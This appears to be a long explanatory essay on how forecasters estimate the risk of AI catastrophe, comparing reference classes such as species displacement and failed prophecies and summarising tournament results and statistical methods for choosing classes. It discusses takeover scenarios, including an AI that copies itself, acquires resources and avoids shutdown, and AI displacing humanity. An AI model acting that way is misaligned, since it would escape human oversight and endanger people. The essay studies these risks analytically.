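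A worried participant answered that this depends on how much of an AI's resources it would take to kill everyone, and asked whether the skeptics would change their minds if it took less than 0.1%. One skeptic agreed that this would sway them. An AI might also make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of using it for something else, much as people have driven many species extinct without meaning to.

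The comparison gives different results for the two outcomes in an AI risk claim, extinction and the loss of human control:

| Who met a more capable newcomer | Did they survive? | Did they keep control of their future? |
|---|---|---|
| Giant ground sloths | No | No |
| Neanderthals | No, apart from traces in the DNA of living people | No |
| Chimpanzees | Yes, in reduced numbers | No, their survival depends on what people do |
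| Ants | Yes | Mostly, because people seldom compete with them |
| The Aztecs | The people did, but the empire did not | No |
| Japan, after an American fleet forced it to open its ports in the 1850s | Yes | Yes, after concessions and rapid modernisation |

These six cases are only illustrations, but they suggest that the class is better evidence for losing control than for extinction.

A fair count would include every first contact, but people remember the conquests best. Norse settlers reached Newfoundland about 1,000 years ago with iron weapons that the local people lacked, but did not stay. In New Zealand, Māori tribes that acquired muskets early used them against their neighbours, in as many as 3,000 battles and raids between 1807 and 1837. The newcomers' technology did enormous harm there, largely because local groups raced one another to use it. That may be a better model for a contest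 between AI companies or countries than the fall of the Aztecs.

Extinction can also take a long time. Suppose that 90% of the species in such a class die out within 2,000 years of the newcomer's arrival, and that the risk is the same in each of those 20 centuries. The chance of dying out in the first century is then

1 − 0.1<sup>1/20</sup> ≈ 11%.

AI could act much faster than hunters with spears, but that claim needs evidence about AI, because the record of ground sloth extinctions can't support it.

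The largest difference is that people are building AI. Ground sloths could not influence what humans wanted, whereas developers choose a system's training data, test it and decide whether to release it. One skeptic expected superintelligent AI to take power eventually, but thought it would keep broadly human values because it would have learned from human data. A concerned participant replied that a system can imitate people without sharing their motives, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking like one. No species in the reference class made its own successor, so past cases can't show how much making the successor helps.

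### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Rosenberg and Karger work, has twice tried to get people who disagree about AI to persuade one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that the tournament defined "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people alive, which is hard to bring about even with a nuclear war.

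Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side moved the other much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody could score their long-range forecasts for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

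The reading material on AI may also have pulled some of the experts' answers towards 5%, because four of the seven earlier risk estimates it listed were exactly that figure.

### Eight weeks with 22 forecasters

Critics thought that the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments about AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, in April and May 2023. It chose 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants whom it expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

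Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
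| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the skeptics said. Someone who starts at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%. The ratio of 20 used in earlier examples would raise their forecast only to about 2.3%.

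An "existential catastrophe" here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which people live comfortably under AI rule did not count. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the emphasis on extinction, saying it was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The table therefore understates how far some participants might accept an AI risk claim.

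The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

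The effect is small on average partly because the skeptics thought such a finding was unlikely. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that the finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. But they gave the finding only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

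### Agreement about capability, disagreement about dates

The two groups almost completely agreed that AI would outperform people at most valuable mental work by 2100, but their estimates of when it would displace humanity differed by 405 years. The institute defined displacement as AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023, so the question itself used the species comparison. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never", but the median skeptic expected displacement eventually. Skeptics thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and companies or governments might hold back the most powerful systems.

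The 1,000-year forecasts look closer, although they covered more than extinction. They also counted AI halving the population or causing a severe fall in human well-being. The concerned group put 35% on at least one of these outcomes before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the centuries from 2200 to 3023. The skeptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (Each figure is a separate median, so the skeptics' three figures add up to more than their overall 30%.)

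Including more outcomes accounts for most of the narrowing when the gap is measured as a ratio. The concerned group's forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics', but less than five times as high for the broader set of outcomes by the same date. In percentage points, the gap by 2100 is larger for the broader set, about 27 points compared with 20, and it shrinks only over the longer period. The skeptics were also far from confident that AI would go well.

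### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humans would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

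In one call, two participants argued about this. Rosenberg and colleagues call them Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, from the concerned group. Wesley compared humanity to the driver of a car that keeps speeding up and has no working brakes. The driver hasn't crashed yet, but Wesley expected a crash unless someone fixed the engine. Blake replied that forecasting extinction by 2100 meant predicting a crash within a particular tenth of a mile. He compared the focus on our own lifetimes to a "pre-Copernican idea". deBoer makes a similar argument about living at a special time.

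Later in the call, Wesley asked whether Blake would still rely on humanity's record of survival if aliens landed on Earth who were far more intelligent than people, wanted different things and found oxygen poisonous. Blake did not answer directly.

Wesley thought Blake's forecast of about 1 in 1,000 didn't fit with Blake's other views. Blake accepted that very powerful AI might arrive this century, and he doubted that people would invent adequate safeguards in time. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of his probability to futures nobody had thought of. Wesley asked why people should end up fine in 99% of those futures. He said that if you rearranged the atoms of the universe at random, almost no arrangement would contain living people.

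Wesley asks a good question, but the image of random atoms is a weak argument for his side. The future starts from a world with eight billion people who will try to stay alive, so survival needs less explaining than it would in a random universe. The alien example is more useful because it isolates the disagreement. Someone who would expect disaster from the aliens but not from AI must think AI will be less capable, less independent or easier to influence than the aliens. Skeptics and worried people can then argue about those differences instead of about humanity's age.

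The study cannot show that starting points caused the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred the groups' starting points from what participants wrote and said, and did not assign anyone a reference class. Someone who already feared AI might have cited the extinct mammals afterwards to explain that fear. Some concerned participants rejected base rates altogether because they thought AI would change the world too much for them to help.

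One concerned participant, who had used the arrival of *Homo sapiens* among other human species as a reference class for AI, did lower their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% because the record was less bleak than they had expected. That reduces the odds by a little under 30%, which is a real effect, but in only one of 22 people. To measure how much reference classes matter, researchers could randomly assign forecasters different classes and compare their answers.

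### The accuracy check of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
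| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but the results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same surge in AI progress. On climate technology, however, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were more so. The experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

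Individual forecasters in both groups beat members of the public by a wide margin, but they did not beat a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. These results give limited support to the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A no-change rule will always do well on such questions, and it can never predict a sudden jump in what AI can do.

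The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. A worried person therefore can't dismiss the superforecasters' low estimates just because they misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad, and a skeptic can't cite their earlier success in geopolitics as proof that they are right about 2100.

The errors about AI would also have little direct effect on the skeptics of 2023, who already gave highly capable AI a 90% chance by 2100. Raising that alone to 100% would take their 0.12% estimate only to about 0.13%. The errors matter more for their date of 2450 for displacement, because if AI keeps arriving earlier than they expect, more of the risk they already accept could fall within this century. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The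 superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel regularly. In its May and June 2026 survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, slightly above the median expert's 62%.

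The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

The faster scenario closely resembles the arrival of a more capable species, yet the median expert still thought a catastrophe on this scale was unlikely. Someone who applied the record of large mammals directly would probably give a much higher probability. But the question counted only deaths, so an expert could answer 10% and still expect people to end up in the position of chimpanzees.

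## Whether any class is close enough, and how to choose between classes

Some people on both sides of the dispute refuse to choose a reference class. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, objects when skeptics use a base rate to end an argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control of AI, object to asking governments to act on a probability of extinction. If they are right, no set of past cases is close enough to AI to give a usable probability.

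### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky accepts that base rates predict everyday projects better than detailed plans do. In one experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only had to say when they would finish expected to finish four days before. On average, both groups finished three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished. A student who considers only when they finished last time will make a good forecast.

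Predicting from past cases works for essays because the habits that produced the earlier essays will also produce the next one. Yudkowsky thinks AI doesn't meet this condition, because it differs more from the members of any proposed class than they differ from one another. He calls such a comparison an analogy. People who cite one as "the outside view" often add that listening to further arguments would only make the estimate worse. The experiments support ignoring further arguments when the predictions are about essays and shopping, but they provide very little evidence about AI. He would rather reason from causes and accept vague, undated predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly.

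Critics answer that whether a new case comes from the same barrel as past cases is a matter of degree. This Christmas isn't a random draw from past Christmases either, and someone with a new baby has good reason to expect a different result. Causal reasoning about AI also has its own reference class, which is clever people thinking about subjects where they seldom get evidence that they are wrong. Such people have often been very confident while contradicting one another. So even if every reference class for AI is poor, the causal arguments may be no better.

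### No class and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the quality of a reference class as a matter of degree. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* begins with coins, whose past tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 was harder to classify, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction by AI much harder to classify than that. They argue that animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

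Without past cases, people can sometimes calculate a probability from a theory. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel. Asteroid researchers combine theory with counts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or lower.

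Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. They don't mind if researchers or companies make such forecasts, and they would let governments use forecasts of things people can check, such as AI's effects on jobs.

### How many forecasts would expose an exaggerator?

A forecaster with a good enough record might not need to explain each number, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of events range evenly from 0 to 1. Forecaster F always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance.

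F is better, but the two differ on only 1 question in 100, and then by less than a percentage point. Suppose the organisers use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. F's average advantage is then on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Luck moves the score on a single question far more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. After *N* questions, the typical error in a forecaster's average score is

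√(0.1 / *N*),

which has to be well below 0.0001 before F's lead is clear. That takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts. With the Brier score, which penalises squared errors, F's advantage is nearer 0.01³ and the number rises to about a trillion.

These numbers hold only if F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores equally wherever their forecasts agreed, and about 100,000 questions would be enough on the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, because roughly 5 of the events would happen, compared with the 10 implied by G's forecasts. It would take even fewer questions to detect a worse exaggerator, who gave 1% to events with a true probability of one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of 300 such events happened would be only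 about 5%.

Organisers could therefore catch someone who exaggerates by asking about many rare events that can be checked soon. But that would not show whether their forecast of extinction was accurate. Höltgen proves that past accuracy is usually a good guide when past and future questions come from the same population. For example, if someone's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 would make the error look smaller than 0.05. Questions about rare floods or bank failures are not obviously from the same population as questions about AI. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe a superb election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

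They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Someone who thinks the risk is probably 0.01%, but sees a one in five chance that it is 10%, will score best by reporting the average of about 2%. But 2% is also the right number for making decisions, because a one in five chance of a 10% risk is a 2% risk.

### Deciding without a number

Deciding whether to guard against a disaster implies a judgment about its probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. Judged on money alone, the safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 1 in 5,000. A government that rejects it as poor value is treating the chance as lower than that.

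Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice raises the same issue, since they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, written by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, asks in response, "by how much?" The essay also describes an imaginary person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the estimate of catastrophe risk to 1 in 1,000. These three numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of coming to believe in a 1 in 1,000 risk already implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000 today. This is a good argument for using numbers, since nobody could have found the inconsistency if the person had said only "very unlikely".

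Rejecting the estimates doesn't make the risk small either. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. Someone who thinks all the estimates are worthless can't also claim to know that the chance is below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable view about who should have to justify their position, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

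Forecasts can be informative even when people disagree about the reference class. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They raised it to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. This is a single success chosen in hindsight, and the forecasters had fresh news every day.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that a probability is useful only if the world can correct it. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt calculated from death records that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. If he had doubled that figure, the same records would have exposed the mistake. But someone who gives AI a 30% chance of destroying humanity will never see a result that proves the number wrong. Governments can still act without agreeing on a probability, as they do when they prepare for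 pandemics. They can fund several approaches, prefer cheap, reversible steps, and do more once observed harm reaches a set level.

This is sensible advice, but it still relies on rough probabilities. Governments prepare for pandemics but not alien invasions because they think pandemics are much more likely. Waiting to act until harm reaches a set level also works only if the harm starts small.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem, that a government can't infer what a policy would achieve from a single probability. Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and climate scientists can project emissions as if nobody tried to cut them. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what people want is also part of making a product that sells. A government needs to know how much a policy would lower the chance of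 catastrophe, and most of the proposed reference classes contain no record of that.

People already use reference classes loosely. According to *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, someone who knew nothing about AI should give it a 50% chance of destroying the world. Almost everyone gives a much lower probability because they know that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But they also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new kind of nutcracker, so they don't treat it as a typical technology. Deciding how far AI is from typical is the hard part.

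### Reference class tennis

Disputes about that question can turn into reference class tennis. The table shows one such exchange, which began with the skeptical argument about beliefs in a coming new world.

| Player | AI belongs with | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A skeptic | Beliefs in a coming new world | Nothing much happens |
| Robin Hanson | The arrival of farming and industry | The world economy speeds up until it doubles every week or two |
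| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the point at which people began to design things that evolution had not | One AI system improves itself rapidly and changes the world |

Yudkowsky offered his class mainly to show how easy it is to come up with one. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that AI obviously resembled their examples and not the others. Beforehand, each person can point to a real similarity, but nobody can tell from similarity alone which one matters.

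His own definition of the term, from a 2012 discussion, is stricter than the usual one. It requires that everyone has a different favourite class, that AI differs from the members of each class more than they differ from one another, and that people cite their classes to shut down further argument. Critics noticed that nobody who meets this definition could be right, so anyone who applies the label assumes what they should prove. They added that refusing to use a reference class still puts AI in one, the class of things that people understand best from the details, and predictions in that class have a record too.

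The 2012 discussion was about Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps has more in common with other advice software than with advanced AI, and that many programs don't give advice at all. Part of this dispute has since been settled, because companies now build agents that carry out long tasks themselves. Google Maps is therefore a poor model for the most capable systems, though that doesn't show that they are dangerous.

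### Correcting a bias or filling a gap

*The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) suggests a way to settle disputes over which reference class to use. It argues that a reference class is useful because it reveals either a cause missing from the forecaster's model or a bias in the forecaster. People who face the same situation repeatedly tend to find the missing causes, but biases last much longer, which is why planners' projects still run late.

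The essay's example is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An education minister who rewards schools for higher test scores may find that scores rise while children learn no more. At first, the minister might know only that many such schemes have failed. Once someone explains that schools can raise scores without teaching better, the minister can also predict when the law won't apply. For example, a central bank can safely aim for higher national output, because no shoe factory gains anything by faking its sales to mislead the bank. The minister then no longer needs to argue about which past schemes are similar.

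This helps less for AI than it might, because people disagree about which causal model is correct. Planners have causal models too, and Kahneman's textbook team needed the base rate because its members trusted theirs. But the essay does suggest how to treat different classes. Failed prophecies are relevant to how far we should trust someone's alarm, because a record of human bias can apply across very different subjects. A record of events helps predict the next event only if they share a cause.

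The essay uses this test to argue against treating Hanson's series of economic revolutions as a reference class. The series has few data points, and the essay finds no single cause that would link farming, industry and future technology. It argues that discovering a large store of documents about the Industrial Revolution would not change what we expect from AI. One reader disagreed, arguing that all these changes may have come from faster ways of spreading new ideas, in which case the documents could be quite informative. Historians can study whether the changes shared this cause.

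Some forecasters would go further and drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view". People use "outside view" for counting similar cases, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, or distrusting anything that sounds weird. Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports some of these practices much better than others, but the shared name makes them all look well supported. People have even called the same model of AI timelines both an outside view and an inside view. These forecasters would name the method instead, which makes it natural to ask which reference class someone used and why.

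Yudkowsky worried that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting". One objection to discouraging the term was that most intellectuals use base rates too little and might turn to worse methods. The objector's example was the claim that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect. Bostrom had written in 1998 that computers reached roughly that level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar claim about later machines. These earlier claims are a reason to distrust the newer one, though another commenter thought Bostrom might have meant only "pretty dumb". The reference class exposes a bias in such claims but doesn't measure how intelligent the AI is.

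### The narrowest class with enough data

Reichenbach's rule, to use the narrowest class with adequate statistics, has trouble even with simple cases, as Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues show in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996). In their example, a patient called Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But Eric also belongs to a narrower class, made up of himself and all the jaundiced patients who don't have hepatitis. Hardly anyone in that class has hepatitis, so the rule seems to imply that Eric almost certainly doesn't have it. The rule needs some limit on which sets can count as classes.

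A narrow class can also be too poorly measured to help. Suppose we know that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. Someone guessing whether a magpie chirps would do better to use the figure for birds, unless they have evidence that magpies are different. A skeptic can defend using the class of all doomsday predictions in the same way, because warnings about AI are a narrower class whose success rate is unknown.

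The defence fails if there is evidence that the narrower class is different, and both sides think they have such evidence. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, explains how to use it when there is enough data. A feature is relevant if cases that have it show a different rate of the outcome, and the ideal class contains the cases that share every relevant feature with the one being judged. In one American case, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler, had carried on seven earlier trips through New York's Kennedy airport. It used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers there. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but nobody thought the court should have used toll collectors as the reference class.

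For AI, the ideal class is probably empty. It would contain inventions that could plan, that might outthink their makers, and that some of their makers feared. When the ideal class has too few cases, forecasters have to use wider ones, which may give conflicting figures, as they did for Venn's consumptive Englishman. Franklin calls this conflict an unsolved problem. Bacchus and colleagues would combine the figures instead of choosing one.

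### A shared cause

Another rule is to prefer cases with the same cause over cases that only follow the same pattern. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that opposites come from each other. Whatever becomes larger was once smaller, and people who wake up were once asleep. He concludes that the living must come from the dead, so souls must exist somewhere before birth. His many examples give this conclusion little support, because whatever makes people wake up does not also bring the dead back to life.

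This rule counts against using religious prophecies of doom and salvation to predict what AI will do. It also counts against comparing AI directly with electricity, which has no goals, although the reasons electricity spread slowly may partly apply to AI. It favours the record of more capable species, provided AI systems turn out to have aims of their own that compete with ours.

The two sides disagree mostly about that proviso. Someone who picks the species class because AI will compete with people has already assumed a large part of the conclusion. It is better to treat the comparison as conditional, using the record of species to help estimate the chance of disaster *if* AI has competing aims. Tests of how AI systems behave can then help estimate the chance that it does. This moves some of the disagreement to a question that researchers can study.

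### Choosing cases before checking outcomes

A third rule is to decide which cases belong in a class before looking at their outcomes, because people often remember cases for how they ended. Arb Research's review of science fiction writers came close to this, whereas Clarke and Eddy's search for Cassandras started from disasters.

One test of a class is whether two people could read its definition and independently list the same cases. "Arrivals of a more capable group" would probably fail, because one person might list the Aztecs and the Neanderthals, and another might add the Norse settlers in Newfoundland and thousands of peaceful contacts between traders. A narrower definition, such as "every island that people first reached in the last 50,000 years", would do better, though its cases would show only what happened to animals.

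This rule prevents cheating but doesn't make a class relevant. A list of all inventions whose names begin with E would pass it perfectly.

### Cheng's proposal for courts

Courts face reference class tennis whenever lawyers use statistics. *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng 2009) gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants to compare herself with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, whose risk is low without any spill. The company wants to compare her with smokers. A jury's intuition would rule out an absurd class, such as women who like sushi and drive red cars, but lawyers know this and offer only plausible ones, so intuition is least useful in the disputes that reach a jury.

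Cheng's solution is to treat the choice as a problem of *model selection*. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against their hours of study. A straight line may miss a real curve in the data, while a very wiggly line will pass close to every point and then predict badly for new students, because it has fitted the noise. A class that is too broad resembles the straight line, and one that is too narrow resembles the wiggly one. Statisticians have formulas that balance the two errors. According to Franklin, Cheng recommends the Akaike information criterion or something similar. The Akaike score is

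2*k* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of rates to estimate and *L* is the probability that the best-fitting rates give to the data. A lower score is better.

If 3 of 10 expert warnings and 1 of 10 warnings from other people came true, separate classes would score 22.7 and a single class 22.0. Lower is better, so the single class would be the better choice. If the figures were 30 of 100 and 10 of 100, separate classes would score 191.2 and a single class 202.2, so separate classes would be better by a wide margin. The rates are the same in both cases, but the larger sample provides enough data to trust the difference between experts and other people.

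If none of 200 religious prophecies came true, a single rate of zero fits the record perfectly, and splitting the prophecies into more classes only adds to the penalty for complexity. So model selection always supports the skeptic who refuses to give one prophecy its own class. But this support is weak, because a record without any variation can't show which features matter.

The method has a more serious limit for AI, because it compares ways of dividing the same data. The rival classes here consist of predictions, centuries and species, and no data set contains all three, so the formula can't choose between them. Cheng claims to solve the problem only for courts, which only have to decide which side's proposed class is better, not which class is best. Franklin thinks the approach is workable but argues that its theoretical basis is open to doubt and that other statistical methods are just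 as credible.

### When the rules disagree

The table applies all four rules to the main candidates.

| Candidate class | Enough cases? | Shared cause? | Cases chosen before outcomes? | Does model selection help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed prophecies | Yes, though many share a method | Only a human taste for such stories | Mostly | Slightly, in favour of one broad class |
| Ordinary centuries | Depends on where history starts | Weak, because most centuries had no comparable technology | Yes | No, because two economic revolutions are too few |
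| Technology forecasts | Yes | Yes for arrival dates, no for catastrophe | Yes in Arb's review | Yes, for example in separating hard predictions from easy ones |
| Past inventions | Depends on what counts as one invention | Partly for speed of adoption, weakly for catastrophe | Sometimes | Not for extinction, because none has caused it |
| Expert warnings | No | Partly, because experts may misjudge harm in similar ways | No, most are famous | No, too few cases |
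| Measured trends | Yes for capability, no for catastrophe | Yes for capability in the next few years | Mostly, but someone chooses the starting date | Yes for capability |
| Displacement by a more capable group | Too few fair examples | Yes, if AI has competing aims | No | No, too few cases |

For the arrival of capable AI, the rules mostly lead to the same two classes, technology forecasts and measured trends. Both have enough cases and a plausible common cause, and researchers can check some of the choices within each class against data. Forecasters can still disagree about the starting date of a trend, but the cases they compare are similar.

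For catastrophe, the rules for choosing a class conflict. There are many prophecies, but their common cause is weak. Displacement has a stronger common cause but only a handful of cases, which people remember because they were dramatic. Someone who insists on plentiful data will choose the 200 prophecies, and the rule of succession gives about 0.5%. Someone who insists on a shared cause might use the six earlier examples of a group meeting a more capable newcomer. Four of the six lost control of their future, so the same formula gives 5/8, or about 63%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise the first figure to about 9% and the second to about 97%.

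Neither number deserves much trust, and the six examples were never a fair sample. But the gap between the numbers shows that people can choose a rule to get the answer they want, just as they can choose a class. A skeptic who knows that prophecies give a low number can decide to prefer large samples, and a worried person can decide to prefer classes with similar causes. One check is whether they apply the same rule elsewhere. Someone who rejects the extinct mammals because AI is too different should also doubt the comparison with coffee, and someone who rejects the prophecies because they had a different cause should be just as strict about the Aztecs.

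## Combining several reference classes

Someone who can't decide whether to use prophecies or ground sloths as the reference class can use both. Muehlhauser (2013) recommended this in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, partly in response to Yudkowsky's complaint that people who rely on only one reference class are overconfident. For example, two past economic revolutions are too few to show that after the next one the economy will take between a month and a year to double.

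The method starts with *model combination*, in which the forecaster makes an estimate from each of several classes and weights the estimates by how relevant the classes seem. The forecaster then adjusts the result for facts that none of the classes reflect. Muehlhauser's example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food all suggest that he will enjoy a certain Thai restaurant. But if he has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, he should change his forecast, even though the reviews and the friend are as reliable as before.

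His evidence that combining works comes from other fields. The election forecaster Nate Silver combines several models, machine-learning researchers do the same and call it "ensemble learning", and the best political forecasters in Tetlock's research, the "foxes", tended to use many perspectives. All of these people eventually learn what happened, so they can give more weight to the sources that did well, which nobody can do for human extinction. The evidence supports using several classes for AI, but it doesn't help much with how to weight them.

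Adjustment is riskier because it brings back the inside view. Muehlhauser thinks it would have worked for the speed of individual computer processors, which had risen steadily for decades. Engineers knew that shrinking components further would cause problems with power and heat, and the trend did break down in 2004. When a reader suspected hindsight, Muehlhauser had a researcher check the chip industry's own roadmaps. These included warnings of a possible barrier in about 2003 to 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that progress would hit it. The industry knew of a good reason to adjust the trend, but its roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still set speed targets that turned out to be far too high.

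### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Freitas-Groff combined six reference classes for AI, each containing several estimates, and left the adjustment to his readers. The table gives his weighted arithmetic means for the first fifty years of superhuman AGI.

| Class | Measure of extinction | Mean | Measure of control over resources | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 6.69% | Share of land, living matter and wildlife taken over | 5.99% |
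| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, bioterrorism, nuclear war and others | 0.00539% | None | |
| Governments and corporations | None | | Share of spending, jobs, citizens and assets | 20% |
| Past inventions | Extinctions caused by threatening inventions | 3.94% | How often major inventions transformed the world | 13.67% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.0718% | Share of work that AI could automate | 30.5% |
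| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems for cars, drugs and meat | 2.29% | None | |

The species class required the most judgment. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them. But as far as Freitas-Groff knows, no other great ape has driven a species extinct, so humans may be an unusual case. He therefore includes three estimates, which are the full 50%, 6.25% (50% divided by the eight species of great ape) and 0.11% (50% divided by 450 species of primate). He also uses data on mammals that people brought to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and new herbivores had no effect.

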